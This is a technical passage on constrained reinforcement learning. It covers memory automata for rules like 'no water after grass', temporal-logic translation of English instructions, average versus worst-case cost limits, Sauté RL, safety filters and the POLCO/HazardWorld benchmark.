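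$$\nu_\pi(x,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(x_t=x,\;a_t=a).$$

The occupancy ν(x, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state x taking action a. Expected discounted cost is the sum of ν(x, a) × C(x, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The same formula gives expected discounted reward when reward replaces cost. Two policies with the same occupancies therefore have the same expected discounted reward and cost, even if they choose actions in different ways.

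Now take any policy that uses the full history, and construct a simpler one that chooses action a in state x with probability

$$\pi'(a\mid x)=\frac{\nu_\pi(x,a)}{\sum_b \nu_\pi(x,b)} .$$

In each augmented state, the new policy takes each action as often as the old one did on average. This gives it the same occupancies, and so the same reward and cost. For example, suppose an agent that has touched grass crosses the water only if it touched exactly three patches, which happens in a fifth of such runs. A policy that ignores the number of patches and crosses with probability 0.2 whenever the memory state is grassed has the same reward and cost.

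*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M thresholds, some best policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. So with one threshold, the agent needs to randomise between two actions in at most one augmented state. In the pool example, that state is the water's edge with the memory state "grassed".

How often the agent may cross after touching grass depends on how many runs touch grass. If 80 per cent of runs did so instead of half, a permitted violation probability of 0.1 would allow the agent to cross in one in eight of those runs. If only 10 per cent did, it could cross in all of them.

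Altman's result covers limits on averages. To keep within a budget in every run, the agent must also track how much of the budget remains.

### Traces of the past and hidden triggers

The flag is redundant if the environment's state already shows whether the earlier event happened. If grass always leaves mud on the robot's wheels, and only grass does, a cost function can use the mud instead of the flag. Likewise, if the only way to the pool is across the grass, the rule is equivalent to a ban on that pool.

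An imperfect trace may be as good as a flag or no use at all, depending on the threshold. Suppose mud appears in four out of five runs that touched grass, and never in runs that didn't. A policy without memory can take the detour when it sees mud and otherwise cross. It breaks the rule in 10 per cent of runs and crosses in 60 per cent, which earns 0.84, the same as the agent with the flag at a permitted violation probability of 0.1. But if the permitted probability is 0, the agent without memory must always take the detour, because clean wheels don't prove that it stayed off the grass. It then earns 0.6, as it would if there were no mud.

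In Low and Kumar's experiments, agents without a history summary still performed decently in almost all tasks. The researchers suggest that such an agent can learn which current states tend to follow safe or unsafe histories. For example, a robot that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for some time, so its present speed is a useful guide to its recent average. Their target also tolerated violations in 10 per cent of runs, so an agent could meet it with an imperfect guide.

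Partial observation makes these rules harder to follow because the agent may not know whether the triggering event has happened. A household rule might forbid running the vacuum cleaner after the baby has gone to sleep in another room. The automaton for this rule is as simple as the one for grass, but a robot in the kitchen can't observe the trigger. If a separate monitor covers the baby's room, it can maintain the flag and send it to the robot. Otherwise the robot has to work with a *belief*, the probability that the flag is up given everything the robot has observed.

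Suppose the baby is asleep half the time, and a microphone picks up sleep-breathing in nine out of ten checks when the baby is asleep and never when it is awake. After one silent check, the probability that the baby is asleep is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. After two independent silent checks, it is about 1 per cent. The latest reading is "silent" in both cases, so the robot must remember the earlier one to distinguish them. No number of silent checks brings the probability to zero, so the robot can never vacuum on this evidence if the threshold is zero.

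In general, the belief must cover the hidden parts of the environment as well as the memory state. A belief consists of probabilities that can vary continuously, so even a two-state flag no longer gives a short list of cases. Bacchus and colleagues mention that their technique extends to partially observed problems, but leave the extension to future work.

### Temporal logic

For a short rule, a designer can draw the automaton by hand. The designer can also write the rule as a formula in *temporal logic* and have a program construct the automaton. Temporal logic adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of linear temporal logic (LTL) for runs that end. In this version, G φ means that φ holds at every step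 from now on, and F φ means that it holds at some step from now on. X φ means that there is a next step and φ holds there, while N φ requires φ at the next step only if there is one. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some step from now on and φ holds at every step before then.

The grass rule becomes

$$G\big(\text{grass}\rightarrow N\,G\,\neg\text{water}\big),$$

which means that whenever the agent is on grass, it is never on water from the next step onwards. Writing X instead of N would introduce a mistake. An agent whose run ended on grass would break the rule because X demands a further step.

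A program can build the automaton by working out what remains of the rule after each step. As long as the agent avoids grass, the whole formula remains. Once the agent steps on grass, only G ¬water remains, which bans water for the rest of the run. If the agent then steps on water, the remaining formula cannot be satisfied. These three remainders are the memory states clear, grassed and broken. Ansarifard and colleagues cite the general result that every formula in this version of the logic has an equivalent finite automaton.

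Bacchus and colleagues instead used a logic whose formulas refer to the past, since they thought a reward should depend on what has already happened. The condition for a violation is "water now, and grass at some earlier step". To evaluate it, a program stores one bit, which becomes 1 when the agent is first on grass and stays 1 afterwards. The agent incurs a cost when it is on water and the bit was 1 at the previous step. Longer formulas need a bit for each part that refers to the past, so a formula with L parts needs at most 2^L labels.

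Later work has made the automaton's output more informative. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds monitors that give graded feedback throughout a run instead of a single true-or-false result. This makes it easier for an agent to learn from long tasks.

A formula can also contain an obligation that the speaker never intended. Suppose someone tells a robot to "stay out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4". If the formula uses U, a robot that never enters the parking lot still breaks the rule unless it eventually reaches the house. The English word "until" can mean either U or a weaker operator, "weak until", which imposes only the prohibition.

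### Translating English into formulas

Most people can't write these formulas, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested several current systems in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same runs satisfied both. A separate program checked this, so a correct formula still counted if it was written differently from the reference.

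The first benchmark has 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places and handles objects. The second has 1,992 sentences about five colours, with deeply nested conditions whose structure did not appear in the training data. The third has 599 commands for a rover in a mine. The table shows the percentage of correct translations.

| Translator | Places and objects | Nested conditions | Mine rover |
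|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| New classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

The classifier, Schön and colleagues' own system, is small enough to run on a robot. For the first and third benchmarks, it answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a fixed program assembles the answers into a formula. For the nested conditions, the classifier chooses the formula's symbols level by level. Every resulting formula is grammatical, but a fifth of those on the first benchmark have the wrong meaning.

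*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a much wider gap on a harder test, in which the correct formula depends on the sentence's context. Of its system's outputs, 93.7 per cent were grammatical and 86.2 per cent also passed checks for contradictions and trivial formulas, but only 27.8 per cent had the right meaning. General-purpose models from 2024 scored between 7 and 15 per cent on this test, but the newer models in the table were not tested on it.

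Rules that need more memory also seem to be harder to translate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), the source of the sentences about colours, found that models succeeded less often as the automaton for the formula grew. They also did worse with larger formulas and more deeply nested time operators. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently.

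In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most of the requirements well but often reversed the "if-then" of one. The same mistake would turn the rule "if you have touched grass, stay off the water" into "if you are off the water, you have touched grass", which would require an agent that had never touched grass to stand in the water.

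In other cases the English itself is unclear. *LTLGuard* (2026) quotes a benchmark sentence that reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers couldn't work out what it meant, even with the reference formula.

A cost threshold does not protect against these errors, because it limits violations of the formula, not of the sentence. Suppose 91 per cent of instructions become correct formulas, as with Claude Opus 5.5 on the first benchmark, and the agent breaks each formula in at most 5 per cent of runs. If the agent always broke the instructions behind the incorrect formulas, the average violation probability across all instructions could reach 13.6 per cent. Lowering the threshold to zero would still leave 9 per cent.

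## What a threshold on the average allows

Suppose someone gives a robot shoes that survive five steps on lava and limits its expected number of steps on lava to five. The robot can meet that limit and still ruin the shoes in half of all runs, because ten steps on lava in those runs and none in the rest average five.

More extreme splits are also possible. If N is the number of steps on lava in a run and its average is at most h, then for any positive n

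$$P(N\ge n)\;\le\;\frac{h}{n}.$$

If the average number of steps on lava is at most h, the probability of a run with n or more such steps is at most h/n, because those runs contribute at least n × P(N ≥ n) to the average. With h = 5, the robot could take six steps on lava in five runs out of six, or spend all 200 steps of a HazardWorld run on lava in one run out of 40, if it avoided lava in the other runs.

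Such a split can occur without randomness in the environment. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, under a limit on average cost. The agents pursued performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost stayed within the limit, but the cost of individual runs varied widely.

### When the unlikely case arises

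In the earlier example, the rule forbids water after grass, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing the pool and 0.6 for the detour. If only one run in ten touches grass, a limit of 0.1 on the violation probability lets the robot cross every time. But it will then break the rule every time it reaches the pool after walking on grass, even though the limit seemed to allow only one violation in ten.

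If the robot solved the problem again at the water's edge, with a fresh limit of 0.1, it would cross only one time in ten. Over all runs, the violation probability would fall to 0.01 and the average reward from 1 to 0.964. The original plan was the best one at the start, but it violates the same limit when applied from the water's edge. This conflict cannot arise without a constraint because, by Bellman's principle of optimality, a best plan remains best in every situation it can lead to.

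Moshe Haviv published an example in 1996 in which the conflict is reversed. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through it in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). A process enters one of two branches with equal probability. On the first, the agent has no choice to make, and the process spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. On the second, the agent chooses between action a, which earns 10 per step with at most 5 per cent of the time in bad states, and action b, which earns 20 per step with 10 per cent of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent.

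Choosing b would bring the average, calculated from the start, to 15 per cent, so the agent must plan to choose a. An agent that began at the decision point under the same limit would choose b. Haviv objected that the agent gives up half its reward because of a bad branch it already knows it has escaped.

The plan is too lax at the pool and too strict in Haviv's example for the same reason. The limit covers all branches together, so each branch gets whatever the others leave over. If the process reaches a branch with probability p, and the other branches have an average cost of c, the remaining limit on that branch is

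$$h'=\frac{h-(1-p)\,c}{p}.$$

For Haviv's decision point, this gives (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out b. For the robot that has touched grass, it gives (0.1 − 0.9 × 0)/0.1 = 1, which allows the robot to violate the rule with certainty.

Rare branches can get absurdly large allowances. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person limits the expected share of time spent broke to 30 per cent. A prudent person who doesn't win the lottery is broke 20 per cent of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the losing branch uses up 0.198 of the 0.30 limit and leaves 0.102. Being broke all the time after a win would add only 0.01, so the best plan is to squander the winnings.

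An agent that replans with the remaining limit reproduces its original plan, including the parts that look wrong. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, turn this into an algorithm by making the remaining threshold r part of the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action u and a new threshold r′ for every state x′ that might come next. For a limit on the average, the choice must satisfy

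$$d(x,u)+\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u)\,r'(x')\;\le\;r,$$

where d(x, u) is the cost of the current step. In the pool example, the planner starts with 0.1 and assigns 0 to the runs without grass and 1 to the runs with it. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, reach a similar conclusion for a broad class of problems: plans stay consistent over time once the state includes the right variable. The price is a larger problem, with a continuous extra variable and a threshold to choose for every possible next state.

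Replanning with a fresh limit avoids this work but doesn't guarantee that the original limit will hold. In Haviv's example, the agent would choose b at the decision point, and the overall average would rise to 15 per cent. If a robot has touched grass and then meets ten pools, with a fresh limit of 0.1 at each, its chance of breaking the rule at least once can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

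Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would then exclude the branch without a decision, and b would be the right choice both at the start and at the decision point. At the pool, a separate limit of 0.1 for runs with grass would allow one crossing for every ten of those runs. The designer must then decide which situations get their own limit, which may not be clear from the speaker's words.

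### Stricter limits

Let Z be the total cost of a run, such as the number of steps on lava, and let d be the budget, the highest total that a run should have. Designers can choose among at least five limits:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[Z]\le d\\
\text{probability:}\quad & P(Z>d)\le\varepsilon\\
\text{worst cases:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\le d\\
\text{every run:}\quad & P(Z\le d)=1\\
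\text{every moment:}\quad & P\Big(\textstyle\sum_{k=0}^{t}C_k\le d\ \text{for all } t\Big)=1
\end{aligned}$$

Here C_k is the cost at step k. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, those in the top 1 − α share. With α = 0.9, it averages the worst tenth. It can be calculated as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,Z-\nu)]}{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

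where the best ν is the cost at which the worst cases begin. Researchers also use the term *anytime constraint* for a limit that holds at every moment.

The table compares four policies for a robot with a budget of five steps on lava.

| Steps on lava | Average | Runs over budget | Average of worst tenth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in half the runs, 10 in the rest | 5 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
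| 0 in 95% of runs, 60 in the rest | 3 | 5% | 30 | 60 |
| 0 in 99% of runs, 40 in the rest | 0.4 | 1% | 4 | 40 |
| 4 in every run | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 |

All four policies satisfy the limit on the average. With ε = 0.1, all but the first satisfy the limit on probability. Only the last two satisfy the limit on the worst tenth, and only the last satisfies the limit on every run.

A limit on every run implies the limit on the worst cases, which in turn implies the limits on average and probability. The worst tenth of runs have an average cost at least as high as that of all runs, so if the former is within d, the latter is too. At most a tenth of runs can then exceed the budget, because if more did, every run in the worst tenth would exceed it, and so would their average. The limits on average and probability don't imply each other. A robot that spends 200 steps on lava in 5 per cent of runs, and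 none in the rest, satisfies the limit on probability, but its average of ten steps exceeds the limit on the average.

Sootla and colleagues point out that if costs are never negative, limiting the final total of every run is the same as limiting the running total at every moment, because the running total can never fall. The two limits differ if the agent can reduce its total. Suppose a repair takes two steps off the count. A robot that takes seven steps on lava and then gets a repair finishes with a count of five, which is within its budget, although it was over budget before the repair.

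Stricter limits reduce the reward an agent can earn. In the pool example with grass in half of all runs, an agent with memory earned 0.84 under a limit of 0.1 on the violation probability and 0.80 under a ban on violations. A limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs falls between the two. If the violation cost is 1 for a run that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, this average is ten times the violation probability. A limit of 0.1 on it therefore permits a violation probability of only 0.01 and a reward of 0.804.

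Sometimes no policy satisfies the strictest limits. In Haviv's example, half the runs spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states whatever the agent does, so no policy can meet a limit of 12.5 per cent on every run. Similarly, if a robot might slip onto lava at random, no policy can guarantee that it obeys a ban on lava.

Every limit except the one on the average generally requires the agent to keep a running total of its costs. A CVaR limit also requires the designer to find the cut-off ν, and few runs provide useful data. Sootla and colleagues, for example, sorted the sampled runs by cost and averaged only the costliest 1 per cent.

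A stricter limit does not always make plans consistent over time either. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first it will take 11, 9 or 9 steps on lava, and in the second 20, 0 or 0, with the three outcomes in each room equally likely. The average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes is 10 in either room, so the plan meets a limit of 10 in both. Before the robot knows which room it will enter, the same measure is 12.25, so the plan exceeds the limit. Chow and Pavone give an example with this structure, and another in which a limit on variance makes an agent seek losses. In their second example, a run has a cost of 10 or 20 with equal probability, for a variance of 25. If the limit is lower than that, the agent can comply by adding an unnecessary 10 to the lower-cost run, so that both runs have a cost of 20.

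### Sauté RL

To enforce a limit on every run, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") adds the remaining budget to the state. This budget falls only when the agent actually incurs a cost, whereas Chow and Pavone's remaining threshold depends on how the planner divides an average among possible futures.

The agent starts with z₀ = d. After each step,

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C_t}{\gamma}.$$

With γ = 1, a robot with a budget of five has four left after its first step on lava and zero after its fifth. A sixth takes z below zero. With γ below 1, later violations count for less, so dividing by γ increases whatever budget remains. An agent with a budget of 1 and γ = 0.9 has 2.09 after seven safe steps, enough for two violations. Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1 in all their Sauté experiments.

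The method then replaces the reward by

$$\tilde R(s_t,z_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}R(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected reward would stay within budget with probability one. A computer needs a finite n, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the value of the best policy approaches its value in the infinite case as n grows. The problem no longer has a separate constraint, so an ordinary learning algorithm can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier. The designer only has to modify the environment so that it reports z and the new reward.

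But a finite n is a fixed penalty, so a large enough reward could still justify a small risk of exceeding the cost threshold. Very large values of n cause numerical problems. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but there were more of these runs at 10,000 and 100,000. The agent also has no reason to limit the damage once it has exceeded the threshold, because every later step brings the same penalty whatever it does.

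The clearest results come from a task called Point Goal, in which a simulated robot must drive around a large hazard to reach a goal. The budget was 20. The table shows costs and rewards measured during training.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16.18 | 52 | 55.08 | 2.89 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 17.92 | 52 | 58.04 | 2.93 |
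| Lagrange multiplier | 19.21 | 52 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.93 | 0 | 33.02 | 2.90 |
| Sauté RL | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

The unconstrained agent's average cost was already within the limit, so the two methods that enforce only that limit did not need to change its behaviour much. With either method, at least a tenth of runs had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté RL earned somewhat less reward, and at least 99 per cent of its runs had no cost. Its average cost was 0.19, so the remaining runs, at most one in a hundred, had an average cost of about 19 or more. When Sootla and colleagues tested the trained policies separately, a few runs still exceeded the budget. The theorem guarantees compliance in every run for the ideal solution, which the trained network only approximates.

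The choice of task also affected how well the method could do. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard in the same place in every run because random placement might have made some runs impossible to complete within budget.

Another experiment removed z from the policy's input but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused, which hurt its performance. On a single pendulum that always started near the same position, removing z did little harm, since the remaining budget at any given time was similar in every run.

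Because z is part of the input, the user can also change the budget without retraining. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the limit. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 complied better.

### Simmer

Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations while the agent is still learning. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) try to reduce these violations with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually relaxes it. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of violations early in training.

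The simplest version follows a fixed schedule. On a set of robot tasks with a final budget of 25, training began with a budget of 10, which rose by 5 every 200 rounds. A more responsive version compares the measured cost c_k in round k with a reference budget b_k and sets

$$d_{k+1}=d_k+\mathrm{clip}\Big(K_p e_k+K_i\sum_{i\le k}e_i\Big),\qquad e_k=b_k-c_k .$$

K_p and K_i set how strongly the budget responds to the latest error and to the accumulated errors, respectively, and "clip" limits the size of each change. If the agent overspends, its next budget shrinks. Another version learns when to raise, keep or lower the budget. It earns a reward of 2 for lowering the budget after clear overspending or for raising it when costs are well below the limit.

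On six robot tasks with a limit on the average, the fixed schedule's cost per step over all of training was 22 to 30 per cent lower than that of a well-tuned Lagrangian method. On the version of Point Goal in this set, the cost fell from 2.51 to 1.77 per hundred steps. The final rewards were lower on four tasks and higher on two. The first burst of violations was smaller but did not disappear. Simmer includes no proof of safety during training.

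The Simmer paper also argues that tracking the remaining budget, z, is often crucial for limits on the average. Altman's result implies that the best policy for such a limit doesn't need z, so the benefit probably comes from easier learning. An agent without z may learn only after the run that it has exceeded the budget, while an agent with z can see at every step how much is left.

### Limits over endless runs

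Cordiano and colleagues' method for endless runs counts only the first violation, so the best policy ignores the rule after breaking it once. In their simulation, a vehicle steers around a rectangular obstacle while random disturbances push it off course. Once it has hit the obstacle, it takes the lowest-cost route to its destination, even if that means continuing through the obstacle.

The trained controller met the 0.1 limit on violation probability from 168 of 185 starting positions. The probability was between 0.1 and 0.2 from 11 of the others, and between 0.2 and 0.71 from the remaining 6. Cordiano and colleagues attribute such errors to imperfect learning or too little data.

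The learned controller was also compared with a controller that simulates 25 possible futures at every step and replans. From one starting position, the learned controller hit the obstacle in 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for the replanning controller. Its average cost was 528, compared with 672, partly because it took the short way after a collision. It needed 0.01 seconds per decision, while the replanning controller needed nearly 3.

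The learned controller keeps using the Lagrange multiplier calculated for its starting position until the run ends or the first violation occurs. The replanning controller sets up a new problem at every step, and Cordiano and colleagues note that this makes the violation probability of the whole run hard to determine. They prove that their own method converges to a policy that meets the limit without randomising. The proof requires the violation probabilities of successive policies to converge, which would not happen in the lava strip example.

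Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, adapt the remaining budget to jobs that never restart, with a limit on the long-run average. Their variable z is the total overspending so far, and it falls when the agent spends less than the limit allows. They replace Sauté RL's potentially infinite penalty by a bounded one:

$$\tilde R=R+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}),\qquad
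\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0<z\le W\\ \Lambda(z-W/2) & z>W.\end{cases}$$

Λ is the maximum penalty rate, and W is the value of z at which the penalty reaches that rate. With Λ = 2 and W = 10, an extra unit of overspending adds no penalty at z = −3, 1.1 at z = 5, and 2 from z = 10 onwards. An agent that works off its overspending gets the penalty back, so over a whole run the penalties and refunds cancel except for Φ at the final value of z.

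Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation of the limit after T steps grows no faster than about √T. The bound on the average violation per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps make it about ten times smaller. The total reward lost relative to the best policy that meets the limit also grows no faster than about √T.

This is still a guarantee about averages, since an agent's earlier good behaviour can offset later violations. The method also assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a known margin, which excludes an absolute ban. It further assumes that the agent can move between all the states that matter in the long run, so it doesn't cover Haviv's example, where the agent never leaves the branch it enters. The calculation takes about S²A × T^2.5 operations for S states, A actions and T steps. For a map of 169 squares,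 four actions and 10,000 steps, that is about 10¹⁵, not counting constant factors.

### Filters that take a sentence

Some designers leave the policy unchanged and add a *safety filter*, which checks each action the policy proposes as it runs and replaces any that might lead to a violation. The filter aims to enforce a budget of zero at every moment, so it never averages good runs against bad ones.

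The mathematics starts with a safety margin g(s), which is negative in forbidden states. A robot heading for a pool may have a positive margin and yet be moving too fast to stop. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* therefore calculates the worst margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(s)=\min\Big(g(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big),$$

where f(s, a) is the next state. If V(s) is at least 0, the present state is permitted, and some action leads to another state where V is at least 0. The same argument applies there and at every later step, so a robot that always chooses such actions never enters a forbidden state. This proof requires a correct margin, a known and deterministic f, an exact V, and a safe starting state.

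*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one neural network to estimate V for many sentences. The network takes an encoding of the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the written constraint, together with a proposed action. The robot carries out the action if its estimated V is above a small positive margin. Otherwise, the filter samples alternatives, some from a policy trained for safety and some by slightly changing the proposed action. Of those that pass the same test, it picks the one closest to the proposed action.

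A separate filter is useful because adding a written constraint to a robot policy's instructions can have little effect on its actions, as Tabbara and colleagues found. In tests on moving objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, their filter reduced violations, and it partly transferred to constraints that were not in its training data. But a neural network estimates V, so the proof no longer applies. For training, the user must also supply a margin function for each sentence, which is easy for "keep away from this fixed obstacle" and hard for "don't spill anything".

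In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) divide the task for a mobile robot into three parts. A language model first translates the safety rule into a form with fields for its type, the object, a minimum distance, and maximum driving and turning speeds. For "keep 0.25 m away from cars", it enters "cars" and 0.25. The perception system then finds the object in the camera images and marks its position on a map. Finally, the filter simulates many short sequences of movements and scores each by its smallest safety margin.

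Vague instructions such as "be quiet around the bed" become combinations of distance and speed. The margin can be the larger of two numbers, one for the robot's distance from the bed and one for how far it is below the speed limit. The robot complies if either number is large enough, so it may move fast when it is far from the bed and may come close if it moves slowly.

One version of the filter lets the original command through if its predicted margin is large enough, and otherwise switches to the safest sequence it has found. The other looks for the command closest to the original that leaves a margin of at least (1 − β)V, where V is the current margin and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 metre may shrink to 0.5 metres, but a margin of 0.1 metres only to 0.05, so the robot slows down as it approaches a forbidden area.

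In simulations and on a real robot, the system followed instructions that a purely geometric filter violated. Another language-based filter often marked such large areas as forbidden that the robot couldn't complete its task. Feng and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee of continued safety, because it looks only a short way ahead and its random sampling might miss a safe sequence. They rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps, and they assume static surroundings. These conditions may not hold for a robot that carries a full tray or works among moving people.

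As built, neither system can enforce a rule about the order of events. The filter of Tabbara and colleagues uses only the current observation, and the form that Feng and colleagues use has no field for earlier events. A filter for "no water after grass" would have to calculate V for the augmented state, which includes the memory flag. It might have to intervene before the robot reaches any water. If a patch of grass has water on every side except the one where the robot enters, and the robot can't turn back, V is negative as soon as the robot steps onto the grass, so the filter must block that step even though the rule permits it.

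## Learning forbidden states and thresholds from text

To follow a rule such as "no water after grass", an agent needs to know which squares are currently forbidden and how much violation is too much. In 2021 Yang and colleagues published POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints), a system that learned to predict both from free-form English. POLCO and HazardWorld defined the problem that later systems have worked on.

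POLCO's engineering is now outdated. Its language component learned English from scratch, using 787 short sentences for the grid tasks, whereas by 2024 *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints* used pre-trained language models. But POLCO has a separate part for each term of the constrained problem, which makes it easy to see where a sentence enters the inequality and where information is lost.

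### How the benchmark pairs sentences with rules

Crowd workers wrote HazardWorld's sentences. Each worker received a picture and a description of the environment, the thing to avoid, and either a budget, a minimum distance or a trigger. A script then searched the sentences for keywords, and a person checked them by hand. The rejected sentences included "asdf" and "Just avoid the perimeter when collecting the objects, and you'll be safe", which is fluent but doesn't identify the forbidden squares.

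| | Grid | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in total | 984 | 2,381 |
| Training sentences | 787 | 1,905 |
| Training maps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Test sentences | 197 | 476 |
| Test maps | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Change of reward at test | key worth −3 instead of 3 | four more goals |

The robot tasks run in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward of 4 for reaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for bumping into a prohibited object (a puddle, vase, pillar, button or moving cube). It receives 109 sensor readings and has two controls, one for driving forward and one for turning.

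The changed rewards test whether an agent can follow the rules while it learns a different task. In the grid, the highest possible total reward falls from 6 to 3, and an agent that learned to fetch the key must now avoid it.

The HazardWorld test set contains new wordings of the same small set of rules used in training. Three kinds of terrain and budgets from 0 to 5 make 18 budgetary rules for the grid, and three triggers with three dangerous terrains make at most nine sequential rules of the "after" kind. A system can therefore do well by learning to match each paraphrase to a rule it has already seen. Rules with a new terrain or a budget above 5 would be a much harder test.

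HazardWorld also reverses the order in which rules arise in practice. Its designers started with the formal rule and asked a worker to put it into words, so every sentence came with the correct cost function. When the owner of a household robot states a rule, nobody has formalized it yet.

The number in a worker's budgetary prompt is the threshold, so "Four is the most number of times you can touch water" has a threshold of 4. The relational prompt included a distance and the sequential prompt a trigger, but neither included a permitted number of violations. Taken literally, both are bans, with a threshold of 0. However, the benchmark randomly draws both a cost function and a limit for each training run. If it ever paired a limit of 2 with "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", a reader could not infer the 2 from the prompt.

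### One sentence on its way through POLCO

In POLCO, a *constraint interpreter* turns the sentence into a map of forbidden squares and a threshold, and a *policy network* uses both to choose an action.

The interpreter first processes the sentence word by word with a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a memory forward from one item in a sequence to the next. The LSTM condenses the sentence into five numbers. POLCO copies these onto each of the 49 squares in the agent's view, next to three numbers that describe what is on the square. A *convolutional* network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere in a grid, then processes the eight numbers per square.

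For budgetary and relational rules, the result goes straight to a final set of layers that produce the predicted *constraint mask* M̂_C, a grid of 49 values with 1 for a forbidden square and 0 for a permitted one. Sequential rules need one more component, because the right mask depends on where the agent has been. For these rules, POLCO adds another LSTM, which receives a summary of the view at every step. The mask should be blank until the agent touches grass, and should then mark every water square in view. This LSTM must learn from examples to track what the automaton tracks with its states *clear* and *grassed*.

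The 2020 version of Yang and colleagues' paper describes a much simpler interpreter that counts how often each word occurs with each forbidden terrain and picks the terrain with the highest probability. This method ignores word order, so it must give the same answer for "no water after grass" and "no grass after water", which an LSTM can distinguish.

A separate LSTM predicts the threshold ĥ from the sentence alone. POLCO combines it with the predicted costs Ĉ so far in a *budget mask*:

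$$\hat M_B(i,j)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{t}\hat C_k-\hat h & \text{if square }(i,j)\text{ is forbidden}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Negative values show how much of the budget is left, and positive values show the overrun. Suppose that the true threshold is 0, that the network predicts 0.2, and that the constraint mask is always right. In a run with water in view throughout, the masks develop as follows:

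| Step | Agent is on | Constraint mask on water | Predicted cost so far | Budget mask on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | grass | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | floor | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | water | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Stepping onto water has a cost of 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 4. Yang and colleagues formally define the cost as C(s, a, x), which can't differ between these two steps unless the state includes a record of earlier events. In practice, the LSTM supplies that record, so the program can handle rules that its formal description excludes.

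For each square, the policy network receives three numbers that describe its contents and one from each of the two masks. It condenses these inputs into a short vector, then appends the predicted threshold, rounded down to a whole number. The budget mask already includes the threshold, but Yang and colleagues found that the convolutional layers could weaken its signal. The last layers assign a probability to each of the four actions.

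For the robot, the interpreter predicts which kind of object the sentence forbids. POLCO adds this label, the predicted threshold and the budget value to the robot's sensor readings, without drawing a map.

### What the policy cannot plan for

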